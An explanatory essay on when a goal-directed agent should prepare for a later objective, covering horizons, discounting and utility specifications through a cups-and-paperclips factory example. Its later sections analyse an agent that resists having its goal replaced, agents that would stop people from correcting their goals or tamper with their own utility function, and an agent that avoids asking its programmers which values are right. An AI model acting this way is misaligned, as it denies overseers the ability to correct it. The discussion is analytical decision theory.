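# When a goal-directed agent starts preparing for a future objective: planning horizons, discounting and the timing of reward

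## The question and the terms it needs

In decision theory and artificial intelligence research, an agent is anything that chooses its actions by how well they serve some goal. People, firms, many animals and some computer programs are agents in this sense. Often the goal is some way off, and the agent must choose when to prepare for it. It can start at once, start just early enough to be ready, or do nothing until the date arrives. Economists treat this as an investment problem, and engineers treat it as a control problem. Philosophers encounter it when they ask whether a person has reason today to serve wishes she won't have until tomorrow.

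*Terminal goal vs Intelligence*, a short puzzle from LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, presents a very simple version of the choice. A superintelligent agent (one far more capable than any human) has the terminal goal of producing cups, but it knows that on New Year's Eve its goal will change to producing paperclips. Its only available action is to start a paperclip factory. The post offers three answers for when the agent starts the factory: now, at midnight as 2025 begins, or at some other time.

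The post's author argues for "now" and presents the case as a challenge to the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Bostrom (2012) put forward in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Whether the case undermines it is disputed, and a later section covers that dispute. On timing, the most useful reply in the comment thread came from a reader who thought the problem was badly posed. This commenter wrote that the agent will ignore paperclips until 2025 if it has one goal, but may prepare in advance if it has another, so that the factory can run at full capacity when the date comes.

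That seems right, because a goal that counts only cups gives no credit for paperclips in any year, so the agent gains nothing from a paperclip factory. Another comment in the thread described a different agent, whose single, unchanging goal is to make cups until 2025 and paperclips from then on. The comment compared this goal to an order for "grue" cups, where "grue" means green until 2025 and blue afterwards, so the order stays the same even when the colour changes. Even in December, while it still makes only cups, this agent gains from preparing a factory to be ready when 2025 begins.

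Even the dated goal doesn't settle when the agent should start preparing. One comment sensibly recommended starting early enough to have paperclips when the time comes and making cups until then, but the puzzle doesn't provide enough information to turn this advice into a date. It gives no figure for how long the factory takes to produce its first paperclip, how many cups it forgoes in doing so, or how many cups a paperclip is worth. Another commenter pointed out that an agent with a consistent preference for cups before 1 January and paperclips after it could work out the exchange rate and the time value of the two goods and "just do the math". The mathematics is not hard, but it requires a few exact terms and some numbers.

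### Goals, utility and preparation

A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to something else. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives the example of a shopper who takes the car keys to open the car, opens the car to drive, and drives to the supermarket to get chocolate. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate, the shopper no longer has a reason to take any of these steps. Chocolate was the terminal goal, at least within the story, and getting the keys was instrumental. Bostrom calls a terminal goal a "final goal".

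Preparation is an action that uses time, effort or other resources now and that the agent takes only because it raises a later payoff. A baker who gets up at three to heat the oven is preparing, because the hot oven is useful to her only for the bread she will sell at six. Economists would call this an investment. An investment often requires more than the purchase price. For new technology, Bostrom also counts the effort of learning to use it and fitting it in with existing equipment. He allows that even an agent with no rivals might leave a technology undeveloped because it foresees no use for it or because the expected return is too low to justify the investment.

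To compare a cost now with a payoff later, the agent needs a scale that covers both, and this is the job of the utility function. The usual mathematical picture treats an agent's whole existence as a history, an endless alternation of actions and percepts (a percept is whatever the agent observes after acting). An agent is then a policy, as *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) defines it, meaning a rule that selects the next action given the history so far. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) writes the utility function as

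ũ : (A × E)^∞ → ℝ

where A is the set of possible actions and E the set of possible percepts. In words, the function assigns one number to each complete history, and the agent prefers histories with higher numbers. Since the agent cannot see the rest of its history in advance, it also has a belief, which is a probability distribution over what it will perceive next, and it ranks its actions by the utility it expects to follow from them.

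The utility function rates whole histories, although final states would be simpler, because a final state may not show what the agent made or when. Suppose two years both end with one working factory and an empty warehouse. The factory ran for ten months in the first year and for a week in the second, and lorries carried away its entire output both times. A function that looked only at the final state would rate the two years the same. A function over histories can count every paperclip and take account of the day on which the agent made it, which is necessary for questions about timing. The agent's utility specification is the exact statement of what the function counts, at which times and with what weight.

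A forum user writing as Gerardus Mercator once set out such a specification in full, in reply to the claim that a sensible paperclip-making machine would spend all its effort, for ever, on guarding itself against threats. The function adds up the paperclips that exist at each moment under a strategy S:

u(S) = ∫ E[paperclips existing at time t | S] dt, with t running from 0 to infinity.

A machine that only ever guards itself scores zero, because it never makes a paperclip. A machine that makes one paperclip as fast as it can and then guards itself scores p × x, where p is the chance that it succeeds and x is the time the paperclip can be expected to last. This score is higher as long as p and x are positive. The second machine probably has a shorter life, but the function has no term for length of life, so survival only matters for the paperclips it leads to. Likewise, preparing by building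 a factory uses up time and resources and adds nothing to the score unless it eventually leads to paperclips.

The weights can also depend on the calendar. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a hedonist with "Future-Tuesday-Indifference". The man cares equally about every part of his future except Tuesdays. When a Tuesday comes, he minds that day's pain like anybody else, but on all other days he would choose great suffering on a coming Tuesday over the mildest pain on a Wednesday. On a Monday he would not buy painkillers for the next day, although he can foresee that he will want them. Parfit thought him irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but argues that the man need not be unintelligent, if intelligence means skill at prediction, planning and the choice of means. The man can predict Tuesday's pain, but he doesn't prepare for it because on Monday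 he gives Tuesday zero weight.

### Deadlines, lead times and horizons

The deadline is the time when the later objective begins to count, or by which the agent must meet it. For the baker it is six o'clock, when the shop opens. The lead time, L, runs from the start of a preparation to its first effect on the payoff. If the first loaf comes out three hours after she lights the oven, L is three hours. The start date is when the agent begins to prepare. To have bread on the shelf at six, the baker can light the oven at three or earlier. The deadline and the lead time determine the latest start that avoids a delay. Whether an earlier start would be better or worse depends on costs, discounting and risk.

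An agent's planning horizon is the latest point in time it considers when deciding what to do. Suppose the baker, at three in the morning, considered nothing that happens after five. She would see the fuel bill and the lost sleep but no sales, so she would go back to bed. Her terminal goal could still be the same as that of a baker who gets up. An observer therefore cannot infer from an agent's failure to prepare that it does not care about the later objective, because that objective may lie beyond its planning horizon.

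### Discounting

A planning horizon cuts the future off at a point. Discounting lets it fade. An agent that discounts gives later rewards less weight than earlier ones, and in the standard version, exponential (or geometric) discounting, each further step multiplies the weight by the same number, the discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1. If u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, the agent maximises the expected value of

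U = u₀ + γu₁ + γ²u₂ + γ³u₃ + …

A reward t steps away has weight γ^t. With γ = 0.95, a reward one step away keeps 95% of its value, one 10 steps away about 60%, one 20 steps away about 36%, and one 100 steps away about 0.6%. A smaller γ means heavier discounting. Economists more often quote the discount rate r, where γ = e^(−r), so γ = 0.95 corresponds to a rate of about 5.1% per step.

*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives two reasons for building discounting into models of agents. It makes the agent value current rewards above future ones, and it avoids infinite utilities. If two agents live for ever, one making 10 cups a day and the other 50, both make infinitely many cups, so their undiscounted totals cannot rank them. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95 per day, the totals are finite. One cup a day for ever then has a present value of 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 cups.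 Half of that value comes from roughly the first fourteen days, a span this report later calls the effective horizon.

The exponential form has a further property that matters for anyone who plans ahead. Some commonly used discount functions, Lattimore and Hutter observe, lead an agent to change its plan as time passes. An agent is time-consistent if, learning nothing new, it carries out the plan it made earlier. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) reports the condition that Hutter and Lattimore found for this. The weights that the agent applies at a later time k must equal the weights that it applied at time 1, all multiplied by the same positive constant. Exponential weights always satisfy it, because

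γ^(t−k) = γ^(1−k) × γ^(t−1)

and the first factor on the right does not depend on t. Some numbers may help. With γ = 0.95 per day, an agent on day 0 gives day 80 a weight of about 1.65% and day 100 a weight of about 0.59%. On day 60 the same agent gives them about 36% and 13%. Both weights have risen a great deal, but the ratio between them is 0.36 on either day. If spending a cup on day 80 for the sake of paperclips on day 100 looked like a good bargain on day 0, it still looks like one on day 60, and equally good.

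Discounting gives an agent less reason to prepare. The effort of preparing comes before the benefit, so the benefit is discounted more heavily. Bostrom accordingly lists a very high discount rate among the things that could stop even a supremely powerful agent from investing in new technology.

### The factory example

The original puzzle lacks the numbers an agent needs to solve it. The version below keeps the cups and paperclips and adds those numbers.

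| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Today | day 0 |
| Period in which cups count | until day 100 |
| Period in which paperclips count | day 100 to day 200 |
| Exchange rate | one cup is worth one paperclip |
| Output of cups | 10 a day |
| Time to build the factory | 20 days |
| Cost of building | 5 cups a day |
| Output of the finished factory | 50 paperclips a day |
| Cost of running the factory | nothing |

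Cups count if made on days 0 to 99, and paperclips if made on days 100 to 199. Each counts once, on the day the agent makes it, so a cup made on day 130 or a paperclip made on day 70 adds nothing to the total. The agent's output of cups falls from 10 a day to 5 while it builds the factory, then returns to 10. The lead time L is the building time of 20 days, so a factory begun on day 30 makes its first paperclips on day 50.

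An agent that never builds ends with 1,000 cups and no paperclips, for a total of 1,000. Building the whole factory means giving up at most 20 × 5 = 100 cups, and if the factory runs on every day that counts, it makes 100 × 50 = 5,000 paperclips. The gap is deliberately large, so that there is little doubt that an agent that gives any substantial weight to the second hundred days will build, and what remains to be explained is when it starts.

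In the basic version, the agent has one fixed utility function, which counts both periods as the table shows. It does not discount (γ = 1), and it looks ahead to day 200. It knows the dates and the building time for certain and is sure to survive to the end. Its resources do not grow, so a cup saved on day 10 is still one cup on day 90. Later sections change these assumptions one at a time, starting with what the utility function counts.

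## What the utility function counts, and on which days

In the factory example, paperclips count if the agent makes them on days 100 to 199. In conversation, people would probably say that this agent wants paperclips from day 100. That description would also fit an agent that wants a full warehouse on the morning of day 100, or one that needs 500 paperclips by then for a customer. Even with the same factory, lead time and calendar, these agents would start on different dates.

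The numbers are the ones in the table above, and the agent does not discount. In every version below, cups count only if they are made before day 100, so the agent gives up no utility by building from that day on.

### Four readings of one sentence

Under the production goal, the basic version, the agent counts the paperclips it makes on days 100 to 199. If it starts on day 80, it builds through day 99 and has the factory ready as day 100 begins. It ends with 900 cups and 5,000 paperclips, a total of 5,900. Starting on day 0 or day 40 gives the same total, because the early paperclips don't count and the agent gives up 100 cups in each case. Starting on day 81 is worse. The factory misses one day of production, which loses 50 paperclips, and one day of building now falls on day 100, which saves 5 cups. The net loss is 45, and the agent loses another 45 for each further day of delay up to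 day 100. An agent that does nothing until day 100 ends with a total of 5,000, which is 900 less than if it had started by day 80. Day 80 is the last day it can start without lowering its total, but so far it has no reason to prefer day 80 to day 0. A positive discount rate would give it one, as a later section shows.

Under the stock goal, the agent counts the paperclips that exist at the start of day 100. If paperclips keep and storage is free, an agent that starts on day 0 has its factory on day 20, runs it for 80 days and has 4,000 paperclips by the count. Each day of delay loses 50 paperclips and saves nothing, so day 0 is the single best day to start. Starting on day 80, which was fine for the production goal, is useless here because the factory would make its first paperclip just after the count. Starting on day 78 gives two days of production, or 100 paperclips, for 100 cups. From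 day 79, the agent should not build the factory, because the paperclips it would make are worth less than the cups.

Under the threshold goal, a customer will come on the morning of day 100 and take 500 paperclips. Suppose that filling the order is worth 500 cups, and that neither a partial order nor extra paperclips are worth anything. The factory needs 10 days to make 500 paperclips, so it must be ready by day 90, and the agent must start building it by day 70. Starting earlier is equally good. If the agent waits until day 71, it can make at most 450 paperclips, so it has no reason to build.

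Finally, under the today-only goal, the agent considers only the current day's output, counting cups before day 100 and paperclips from then on. On day 50, building would cut its output from 10 cups to 5, so it makes cups. From day 100 on, a new factory would still take 20 days to produce its first paperclip, so each day the agent scores zero whether it builds or not. It therefore never has a reason to build, although it would run a finished factory if somebody gave it one.

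### What moves the start date

The production goal measures a flow, the output over a stretch of days, while the stock goal measures what has accumulated by a given moment. Output from before the stretch begins doesn't count toward the production goal, so the agent only needs to be ready on time. Under the stock goal, if the goods last, early output is as good as late output, so the agent should use all the time it has. Gerardus Mercator's utility function, which adds up the paperclips in existence at every moment, gives an even stronger reason to hurry. If the agent applied it to the stock at the start of each day from day 100 to day 199, a paperclip made on day 20 would count 100 times and one made on day 150 only 49 times. A day's delay at the beginning would reduce the total by 5,000 paperclip-days.

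It also matters whether the goal covers a period or a single date. Under the production goal, a late agent still gains from building. Even on day 179 it can have the factory ready for the last day and make 50 paperclips. A single date offers no second chance. Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, give a general form that covers both cases. They separate what the agent is to achieve from when, and write the utility of a dated goal as

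U = k_d u(a_d) + k_(d+1) u(a_(d+1)) + … + k_h u(a_h)

where a_i is the amount delivered at time i, u is the value of that amount and k_i is the weight of that time. They call d the deadline, although they admit that this is not the usual meaning, because d is the earliest time at which a delivery has any value. After h, the horizon, no delivery has value. Their example is a warehouse that takes tomatoes from 8 a.m. Deliveries at each hour from 8 until noon have a weight of 1/10, and the weight then falls in a straight line, from 12/156 at 1 p.m. to 1/156 at midnight. For the production goal, d is day 100, h is day 199 and all the weights are equal.

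This sum works only if the value of one delivery doesn't depend on the others, which isn't true when there is a threshold. Suppose the warehouse wants 100 tons and no more. Then, as Haddawy and Hanks point out, a delivery at 7 p.m. is worth something if nothing has come before it and nothing if 100 tons have. They fix this by counting, at each hour, only the tons that don't take the running total past 100. The sum then works again, but it describes a capped total, which is a less strict goal than the customer's all-or-nothing order for 500 paperclips. An agent that hasn't started by day 75 can still make 250 paperclips for 100 cups. It builds if the goal is a capped total, since it gains 150, but not if the order is all-or-nothing, since 250 paperclips would be worth nothing.

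Moving the threshold to a later date can remove the reason to prepare early. If the customer comes when day 200 begins, the agent needs its factory by day 190 and can start building as late as day 170. It should also wait until at least day 100, because from then on building doesn't reduce the number of cups that count. The agent is therefore right to make no preparations during the first 100 days, even though it plans 200 days ahead and knows exactly what it wants.

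The stock on day 100 can be counted in the warehouse, but the production goal depends on history, which the final state may not show. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) studies rewards that depend on history. One example is a care robot rewarded for making sure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours, which nobody can judge from the state of the room. The standard solution is to add the missing information to the state. If only the first achievement of a goal earns a reward, one extra bit recording whether the goal has already been achieved is enough. The factory agent needs the date and a running tally. With those in the state, methods designed for rewards that depend only on the current state also find the best plan for the original problem. The difference between the stock and production goals therefore affects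 what the agent has to record, and it changes the start date only if that record is missing.

| What counts, besides cups made before day 100 | Best start | Cups that count | Paperclips that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips made on days 100 to 199 | any day up to 80 | 900 | 5,000 |
| Paperclips in existence when day 100 begins | day 0 | 900 | 4,000 |
| Whether at least 500 exist when day 100 begins | any day up to 70 | 900 | 500 |
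| Whether at least 500 exist when day 200 begins | any day from 100 to 170 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Only today's output | never | 1,000 | 0 |

### Joining two periods into one goal

The production goal looks like two goals, one for cups and one for paperclips. It is possible to write it as one. Call a utility function time-bounded if it has a length τ and, for each step t before τ, a reward function R(t) that gives a number for each state and action. Two such functions combine into a longer one:

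(τ₁, R₁) ▷ (τ₂, R₂) = (τ₁ + τ₂, R)

where R(t) = R₁(t) while t is less than τ₁, and R(t) = R₂(t − τ₁) afterwards. The agent applies the first reward function until its time runs out, then restarts the count and applies the second. In the factory example, both functions have length 100. The first gives a point for each cup and the second a point for each paperclip. Joining a third period works the same way, and it makes no difference which pair one joins first.

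The agent has the joined function from day 0, so its goal doesn't change on day 100, just as the order for "grue" cups doesn't change. The next section covers an agent whose goal somebody replaces. A joined function can also give an agent a reason to switch itself off at a set time, which the later section on time limits covers.

An agent with a joined function is time-consistent, and the reason is short. Divide a history into the part before day k, h₁, and the part from day k on, h₂. Its total is then

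U(0, h₁ ▷ h₂) = U(0, h₁) + U(k, h₂)

where the first entry in each bracket is the day on which the counting begins. On day 60 an agent that has only made cups has 600 points behind it. Those 600 points belong to every future still open to it, so they can't change the order in which it ranks them. If building on day 80 was among the best plans on day 0, it still is on day 60. Exponential discounting is often presented as the way to get this property, but here the weight on paperclips jumps from zero to one overnight and the agent still keeps to its plan. What it needs is for the jump to stay on the same calendar day. If paperclips were always to begin counting "100 days from now", the date would recede each morning and the agent might never start.

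### How a later reward reaches an earlier choice

In the production goal, no paperclip earns anything before day 100, yet the agent gives up cups on day 80. The calculation that connects the two runs backwards. It uses the finite-horizon Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V_t(s) = max over actions a of [ R_t(s, a) + V_(t+1)(s′) ]

Here V_t(s) is the most the agent can still earn from time t on if it is in state s, and s′ is the state to which action a leads. V is zero after the last period. If s′ is random, the agent uses the expected value of the last term.

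A shortened factory example with three periods of 20 days shows how this works. Cups count on days 60 to 79 and 80 to 99, and paperclips count on days 100 to 119. In each of the first two periods, an agent without a factory can either make 200 cups or make 100 cups and build one. The table lists the last period first because the calculation starts there.

| Days | Has a factory | No factory, doesn't build | No factory, builds |
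|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 119 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 to 99 | 200 + 1,000 = 1,200 | 200 + 0 = 200 | 100 + 1,000 = 1,100 |
| 60 to 79 | 200 + 1,200 = 1,400 | 200 + 1,100 = 1,300 | 100 + 1,200 = 1,300 |

On day 100, having a factory is worth 1,000 more than not having one. Counting that difference on day 80 turns building from a loss of 100 cups into a gain of 900, so an agent without a factory builds one, and its position is worth 1,100. On day 60, building and waiting are both worth 1,300. Having a factory on day 80 is worth only 100 more than not having one, because the agent can still build it then, and building on day 60 loses the same 100 cups. Working backward from day 100 therefore gives the same tie between early and late starts under the production goal.

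With a longer lead time, the effect begins earlier. Suppose the factory takes 40 days to build, and the agent still makes 5 cups a day while building. An agent with a half-built factory on day 80 can finish it and collect 100 + 1,000 = 1,100. An agent with nothing on day 80 is too late to build one, so it makes 200 cups. Starting on day 60 is now worth 100 + 1,100 = 1,200, against 200 + 200 = 400 for not starting. The half-built factory earns nothing, but on day 80 it is worth 900 more than bare ground because the agent can finish it.

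The today-only agent uses the same equation without V_(t+1), so the paperclips cannot affect its calculation on any earlier day. On days 60 and 80 it compares 200 cups with 100, and in the last period it compares zero with zero.

### Why the agent needs a clock

In the three-period table, having no factory is worth 1,300 on day 60, 1,100 on day 80 and nothing on day 100, though the site looks the same each time. An agent that can't tell the date has to give all three the same value. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) describe how an agent that learns by trial and error then gets conflicting results from one visit to the next and settles on an inaccurate average. They recommend including the remaining time in what the agent observes.

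Their simplest example has two places, A and B. The agent starts in A, where it can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to B for a reward of 1. It can't leave B, and each step there gives a reward of −1. The episode ends after a fixed number of steps, T. The best plan is to stay in A for T − 1 steps and jump on the last, which an agent with a clock can easily do. If T is more than 1, an agent without a clock does best by never jumping. In the factory example, the agent doesn't need a clock for the production goal, because it loses nothing by starting at once. It does need one for the order for day 200, because it can save the 100 cups only if it knows when day 100 has come.

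Pardo and colleagues also gave one standard learning algorithm the remaining time as an extra input on 19 simulated control tasks. This version did better than the ordinary one on several of them, most clearly without discounting, where the ordinary version often became unstable. In one task, a one-legged robot earns reward for the distance it covers. Given the remaining time, it learned to throw itself forward just before the episode ended. The episode ended before it would have fallen, so the fall didn't reduce its reward, and throwing itself forward was a sensible way to maximise what the utility function counted.

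The same point matters for time-consistency. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) criticises an earlier method for imposing a stationary policy, which always makes the same choice in the same state, on a problem where the best choice changes with time. The policy that was best at the start may then not be best later. In tests on financial and control tasks, a method that let the policy vary with time did much better.

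For more complicated timing, one clock may not be enough. Majumdar, Raha and colleagues (2025), in *About Time*, propose "timed reward machines", which are diagrams of the stages of a task with clocks attached. In one of them, a taxi earns 500 points for collecting its passenger only if a clock reads 14 or less, and a second clock is used to penalise it for driving too fast. Where time moves in whole steps, the method adds the clock readings to the state. In a smaller example, two runs contain the same moves in the same order and differ only in where the agent waits for one unit of time. With a discount factor of 0.9, one run scores about 6.4 and the other about 5.1, a difference that a list of the agent's actions couldn't explain without their times.

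### Must the agent really have just one of these goals?

If an agent has a written utility function, its code counts either production or stock, but even a careful listener may not learn which from the sentence "it wants paperclips from day 100". *Underspecifying Desires* (2023), a paper in the philosophy of language, argues that "A wants p" can be true even if p is only necessary, and not sufficient, to satisfy the desire in question. For example, a customer who wants 500 paperclips by day 100 does want paperclips, but telling the agent only that would leave out the number and the date.

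The agent's start date gives only limited evidence about which goal it has. An undiscounted agent that starts on day 0 could have the production goal, the stock goal or the order for day 100. A better test is to offer to buy the warehouse's contents on the evening of day 99, when an agent that started on day 0 has 4,000 paperclips there. With the production goal, it would sell them all for a single cup, since none of them will ever count. With the stock goal, it would want at least 4,000 cups. With the order to fill, it would sell 3,500 for very little and keep the other 500.

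People who set goals for others may not have decided how they would respond to such an offer. Haddawy and Hanks would ask them directly. Their method has the person compare guaranteed deliveries with gambles, for instance by naming the guaranteed amount that is as good as an even chance of four tons or nothing, and builds the utility function from the answers. The person may well be considering the question for the first time, in which case the answers partly create the specification. It seems a mistake to insist that the person had one exact goal all along.

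Researchers in automated planning ran into the same problem. Jon Doyle, a computer scientist at MIT, argued that goals as planners usually state them are not enough to choose actions by, and that utilities are a better basis, though harder to compute with. Still, when Haddawy and Hanks surveyed three planning conferences held between 1992 and 1996, they found that 55 of 67 papers judged a plan only by whether the goal held when the plan finished. By that standard, it makes no difference whether the paperclips arrive on day 100 or day 199.

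Later planning languages have separate expressions for these cases. Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, extend the language used in international planning competitions so that a user can require a condition to hold "at end", "within" a certain time, "always", "sometime", or during a given interval. They explain "hold-after" as meaning that a condition must be true after a given time, which most readers would take to mean from then on. But a plan can satisfy their formula even if the condition is false for a long while after that time, provided it is true when the plan ends. Suppose 500 paperclips must be in stock after day 100, and the plan ends as day 200 begins. An agent that follows the English has to start building by day 70. One that follows the formula can save its cups by waiting until day 100, and can start building as late as day 170.

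## An agent that knows its goal will be replaced

So far, one utility function has covered all 200 days. Now suppose that the agent wants cups and knows that on day 100 somebody will replace this goal with a goal of making paperclips. On any single day, it wants to make the same thing as the agent with the production goal. The two still behave differently because they value future paperclips differently. On day 50, the agent with the production goal gives a full point to a paperclip made on day 150, while the agent awaiting a replacement gives it nothing because it still wants only cups.

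An agent that judges every future by the goal it holds now, including futures in which that goal has changed, uses present-goal evaluation.

### What the cup-maker does before day 100

This section calls the agent the cup-maker before day 100 and the paperclip-maker afterwards. One line of the factory table has to change, because under the production goal cups stopped earning points on day 100, but a plain goal of making cups has no end date. The cup-maker would therefore also give a point to each cup made on days 100 to 199.

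Building before day 100 would reduce the cup-maker's output by 5 cups a day and wouldn't serve its goal, so it doesn't build and makes 1,000 cups. The paperclip-maker starts building on day 100, has the factory ready at the start of day 120, and makes 4,000 paperclips in the remaining 80 days. A factory ready on day 100 would have made 5,000. Because the cup-maker didn't build early, the agent made 100 more cups but 1,000 fewer paperclips, which is a loss by the later goal's measure.

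The replacement reduces the cup-maker's output of cups far more than a factory would. If it kept its goal, it would make 2,000 cups by day 200 instead of 1,000, so it would give up to 1,000 cups for a lock that protected the goal. It would also trade away the paperclip-maker's future tools for a single cup. Similarly, a commenter on *Terminal goal vs Intelligence* suggested that the agent might think of itself as two agents, one of which ends with the year, and expected the cup-loving one to sacrifice the capacity to make paperclips in order to make more cups before it died.

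The cup-maker has a reason to resist replacement even though its goal doesn't mention it, because being replaced means fewer cups. Another commenter thought an agent would resist a change only if its goal included a clause against being changed. That is right if cups stop counting on day 100 anyway, because then a lock protects nothing. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* gives the general argument that an entity that only maximises its utility function, and can foresee that an action will alter the function, will never choose that action. "Never" is a little too strong. The cup-maker would accept replacement if somebody offered it 1,500 extra cups on day 99 in exchange, since it would lose only 1,000 by being replaced.

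### When building is free

*GPT-5 vs AI Alignment*, a later post that restates the puzzle, specifies that starting the paperclip factory does not affect cup production. The cup-maker then ends with 1,000 cups whether it starts the factory on day 0, on day 99 or not at all, so it is indifferent among these options.

An indifferent agent has no motive to build, not even a weak one, because building and not building have equal scores. The utility function doesn't select an action, so something else has to, such as a coin toss or the order in which a program lists its options. An observer who saw the agent build on day 0 would learn how it breaks ties, but nothing about its interest in paperclips. Some designs break ties in favor of not acting. For example, *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), which studies agents that can rewrite themselves, requires a strict gain before an agent makes a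 change, because a change takes effort. Under a similar rule for building, the cup-maker would leave the site empty.

Austin Long, replying to the restated puzzle, showed how little it takes to break the tie. If building reduces the expected number of cups by a tiny amount, the agent waits until its goal has changed. If any other action adds a tiny amount, it takes that action instead. If it can make the replacement less likely, it does. And if it can't predict the new goal, it has no reason to build a paperclip factory, since the new goal might be to have as few paperclips as possible. (Gathering resources that would serve almost any goal is a different matter, which the section on uncertainty covers.)

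### The argument for starting now

The original post's argument for starting the factory immediately has four steps:

1. Intelligence is the ability to steer the future towards desired outcomes.
2. The agent knows that from New Year the desired outcome will be as many paperclips as possible.
3. Starting the factory now leads to more paperclips than starting it later.
4. Therefore an intelligent agent starts the factory now.

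An agent that serves its terminal goal, on the other hand, ignores paperclips until the date arrives. The author concludes that intelligence and the terminal goal can conflict, which the orthogonality thesis is supposed to rule out. *GPT-5 vs AI Alignment* goes further. It reports that the chatbot GPT-5 answered "Now", and infers that alignment is impossible because nobody can guarantee that an agent's goal will never change. The chatbot's answer is weak evidence, because when building is free, "now" is as good as any other answer.

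The simplest reply is that the agent doesn't desire paperclips before New Year's Eve, so steering towards what it desires means steering towards cups. The author answered that the agent doesn't hate paperclips either, and that once the goal has changed, it is better to have some already. The commenter agreed that this was better from the future perspective but called it irrelevant from the current one. This seems decisive against the argument as stated, because step 1 doesn't specify when something has to be "desired", and step 2 relies on what the agent will desire after it has to choose.

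Another reply, the "grue" comparison from the first section, redescribes the two goals as one. But an agent with that single goal would behave differently from the cup-maker. Unlike the cup-maker, it would give up 100 cups to have the factory ready for day 100. It would give up nothing for a lock, for which the cup-maker would give up almost 1,000 cups. The commenter who made the comparison correctly warned that redescribing a goal doesn't affect what a machine does, so one has to find out whether the machine has the combined goal or the cup-maker's before predicting when it will build.

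Another commenter objected that an agent with arbitrarily changing goals isn't rational in the sense of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Their theorem shows that an agent whose preferences among gambles meet certain conditions acts as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function. The conditions apply to preferences held at one time, and both the cup-maker and the paperclip-maker can meet them. But a trader who knew when the goal would change could exploit the agent. Suppose a finished factory is standing on day 99. The cup-maker would trade it for one cup. The next morning the paperclip-maker would give up to 1,000 paperclips to get it back, because a new one takes 20 days to build, so the trader could make a large profit. This is a real weakness, but it isn't a reason to start now. At most, the objection shows that no single utility function fits the agent in the puzzle.

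This is consistent with the orthogonality thesis. The cup-maker can predict the replacement perfectly and calculate exactly how many paperclips will be lost, but like Bostrom's hedonist on a Monday, it gives them zero weight. An agent with the dated goal could be just as intelligent and would build in advance. Goals might still change for the worse, but that worry doesn't depend on agents preparing for the change.

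### Scoring each day by the goal held on that day

It is possible to design an agent that behaves as the post's author expects. Write u_j(t) for the points that the goal held on day j gives to what the agent makes on day t. On day k, present-goal evaluation adds up

u_k(k) + u_k(k+1) + u_k(k+2) + …

The alternative scores each day by the goal the agent will hold on that day:

u_k(k) + u_(k+1)(k+1) + u_(k+2)(k+2) + …

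On day 0, an agent that uses the second sum counts one point for each cup made before day 100 and one for each paperclip made afterwards. If it can't influence the replacement, it has the same reasons to build as an agent with the production goal, so it builds by day 80.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* calls such agents hedonistic and gives an example of what goes wrong when they can influence their goals. A chess-playing agent finds a bug in the text interface that lets it set its own utility function to a constant 1. It then has a perfect score without winning a game, and only has to stop anyone from changing the function back. A hedonistic factory agent with the same access would have no reason to make cups or paperclips.

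An "ignorant" agent also judges outcomes by its present goal, but it predicts its later actions as if that goal would stay in place. On day 0, an ignorant cup-maker expects 2,000 cups, so it sees no need for a lock. A "realistic" one correctly expects 1,000. The paper concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent foresees the effects of a modification and judges them by its current utility function. "Harmless" here means the agent won't change its goal for the worse by its own standard. Such an agent also has reason to stop other people from changing its goal, which is a problem if that goal was a mistake.

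*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) shows how an agent that is unsure which values are right can have a reason not to find out. The agent gives even odds to a goal that counts cakes and a goal that counts deaths, so it values each cake or death at half a point. It can either bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmers which goal is correct. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, for a score of 1.5. If it asks, it will bake the cake or cause the deaths, depending on the answer. Its current values score these outcomes at 0.5 and 1.5, an average of 1, so it doesn't ask. If it instead scores each outcome by the values the answer would establish, the scores are 1 and 3, an average of 2, so it asks.

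That repair works only if the agent can't gain by influencing the answer. Armstrong therefore adds a condition he calls "conservation of expected ethics", under which an agent that knows what its future values will be should have those values now. The condition concerns an agent that regards its values as estimates of something it might learn. If the factory agent knew on day 0 that it would discover on day 100 that paperclips had been right all along, it would have no reason to make cups in the meantime. But the cup-maker in the puzzle expects to be given a different goal without discovering anything, so the condition gives it no reason to start the factory immediately.

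### Reasons today for wishes tomorrow

People also expect their wishes to change, and philosophers disagree about what follows. Nagel (1970), in *The possibility of altruism*, argues that reason requires people to consider their future interests, because the present is only one time among others. In his example, someone who will have reason to speak Italian in six weeks, because they will be in Italy, has reason to learn it now, whatever they want today. He regards such a reason as timeless, meaning that it supports anything that promotes the end, whenever one does it. *Nagel's Internalism*, a chapter by the philosopher Adrian Piper, extends the example by adding that the trip is also a reason to enrol in a beginners' course at the university.

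Followers of David Hume hold that a person has a reason to do something only if it fulfils a current desire or is a means to fulfilling one. Nagel tested this view with the case of someone who now wants to eat a persimmon tomorrow but won't want to when tomorrow comes. On the Humean view, this person has a reason to get a persimmon, which Nagel found clearly irrational. *A defense of humeanism from Nagel's persimmon* (2002) replies that Humeanism can account for both this person's conduct and ordinary prudence. Most people have present desires about their own future, such as wanting to get by in Italy next month, and these give them reasons to prepare. The cup-maker has no such desire, so on the Humean view it has no reason to build. If Nagel's principle applies to the cup-maker, it should build by day 80.

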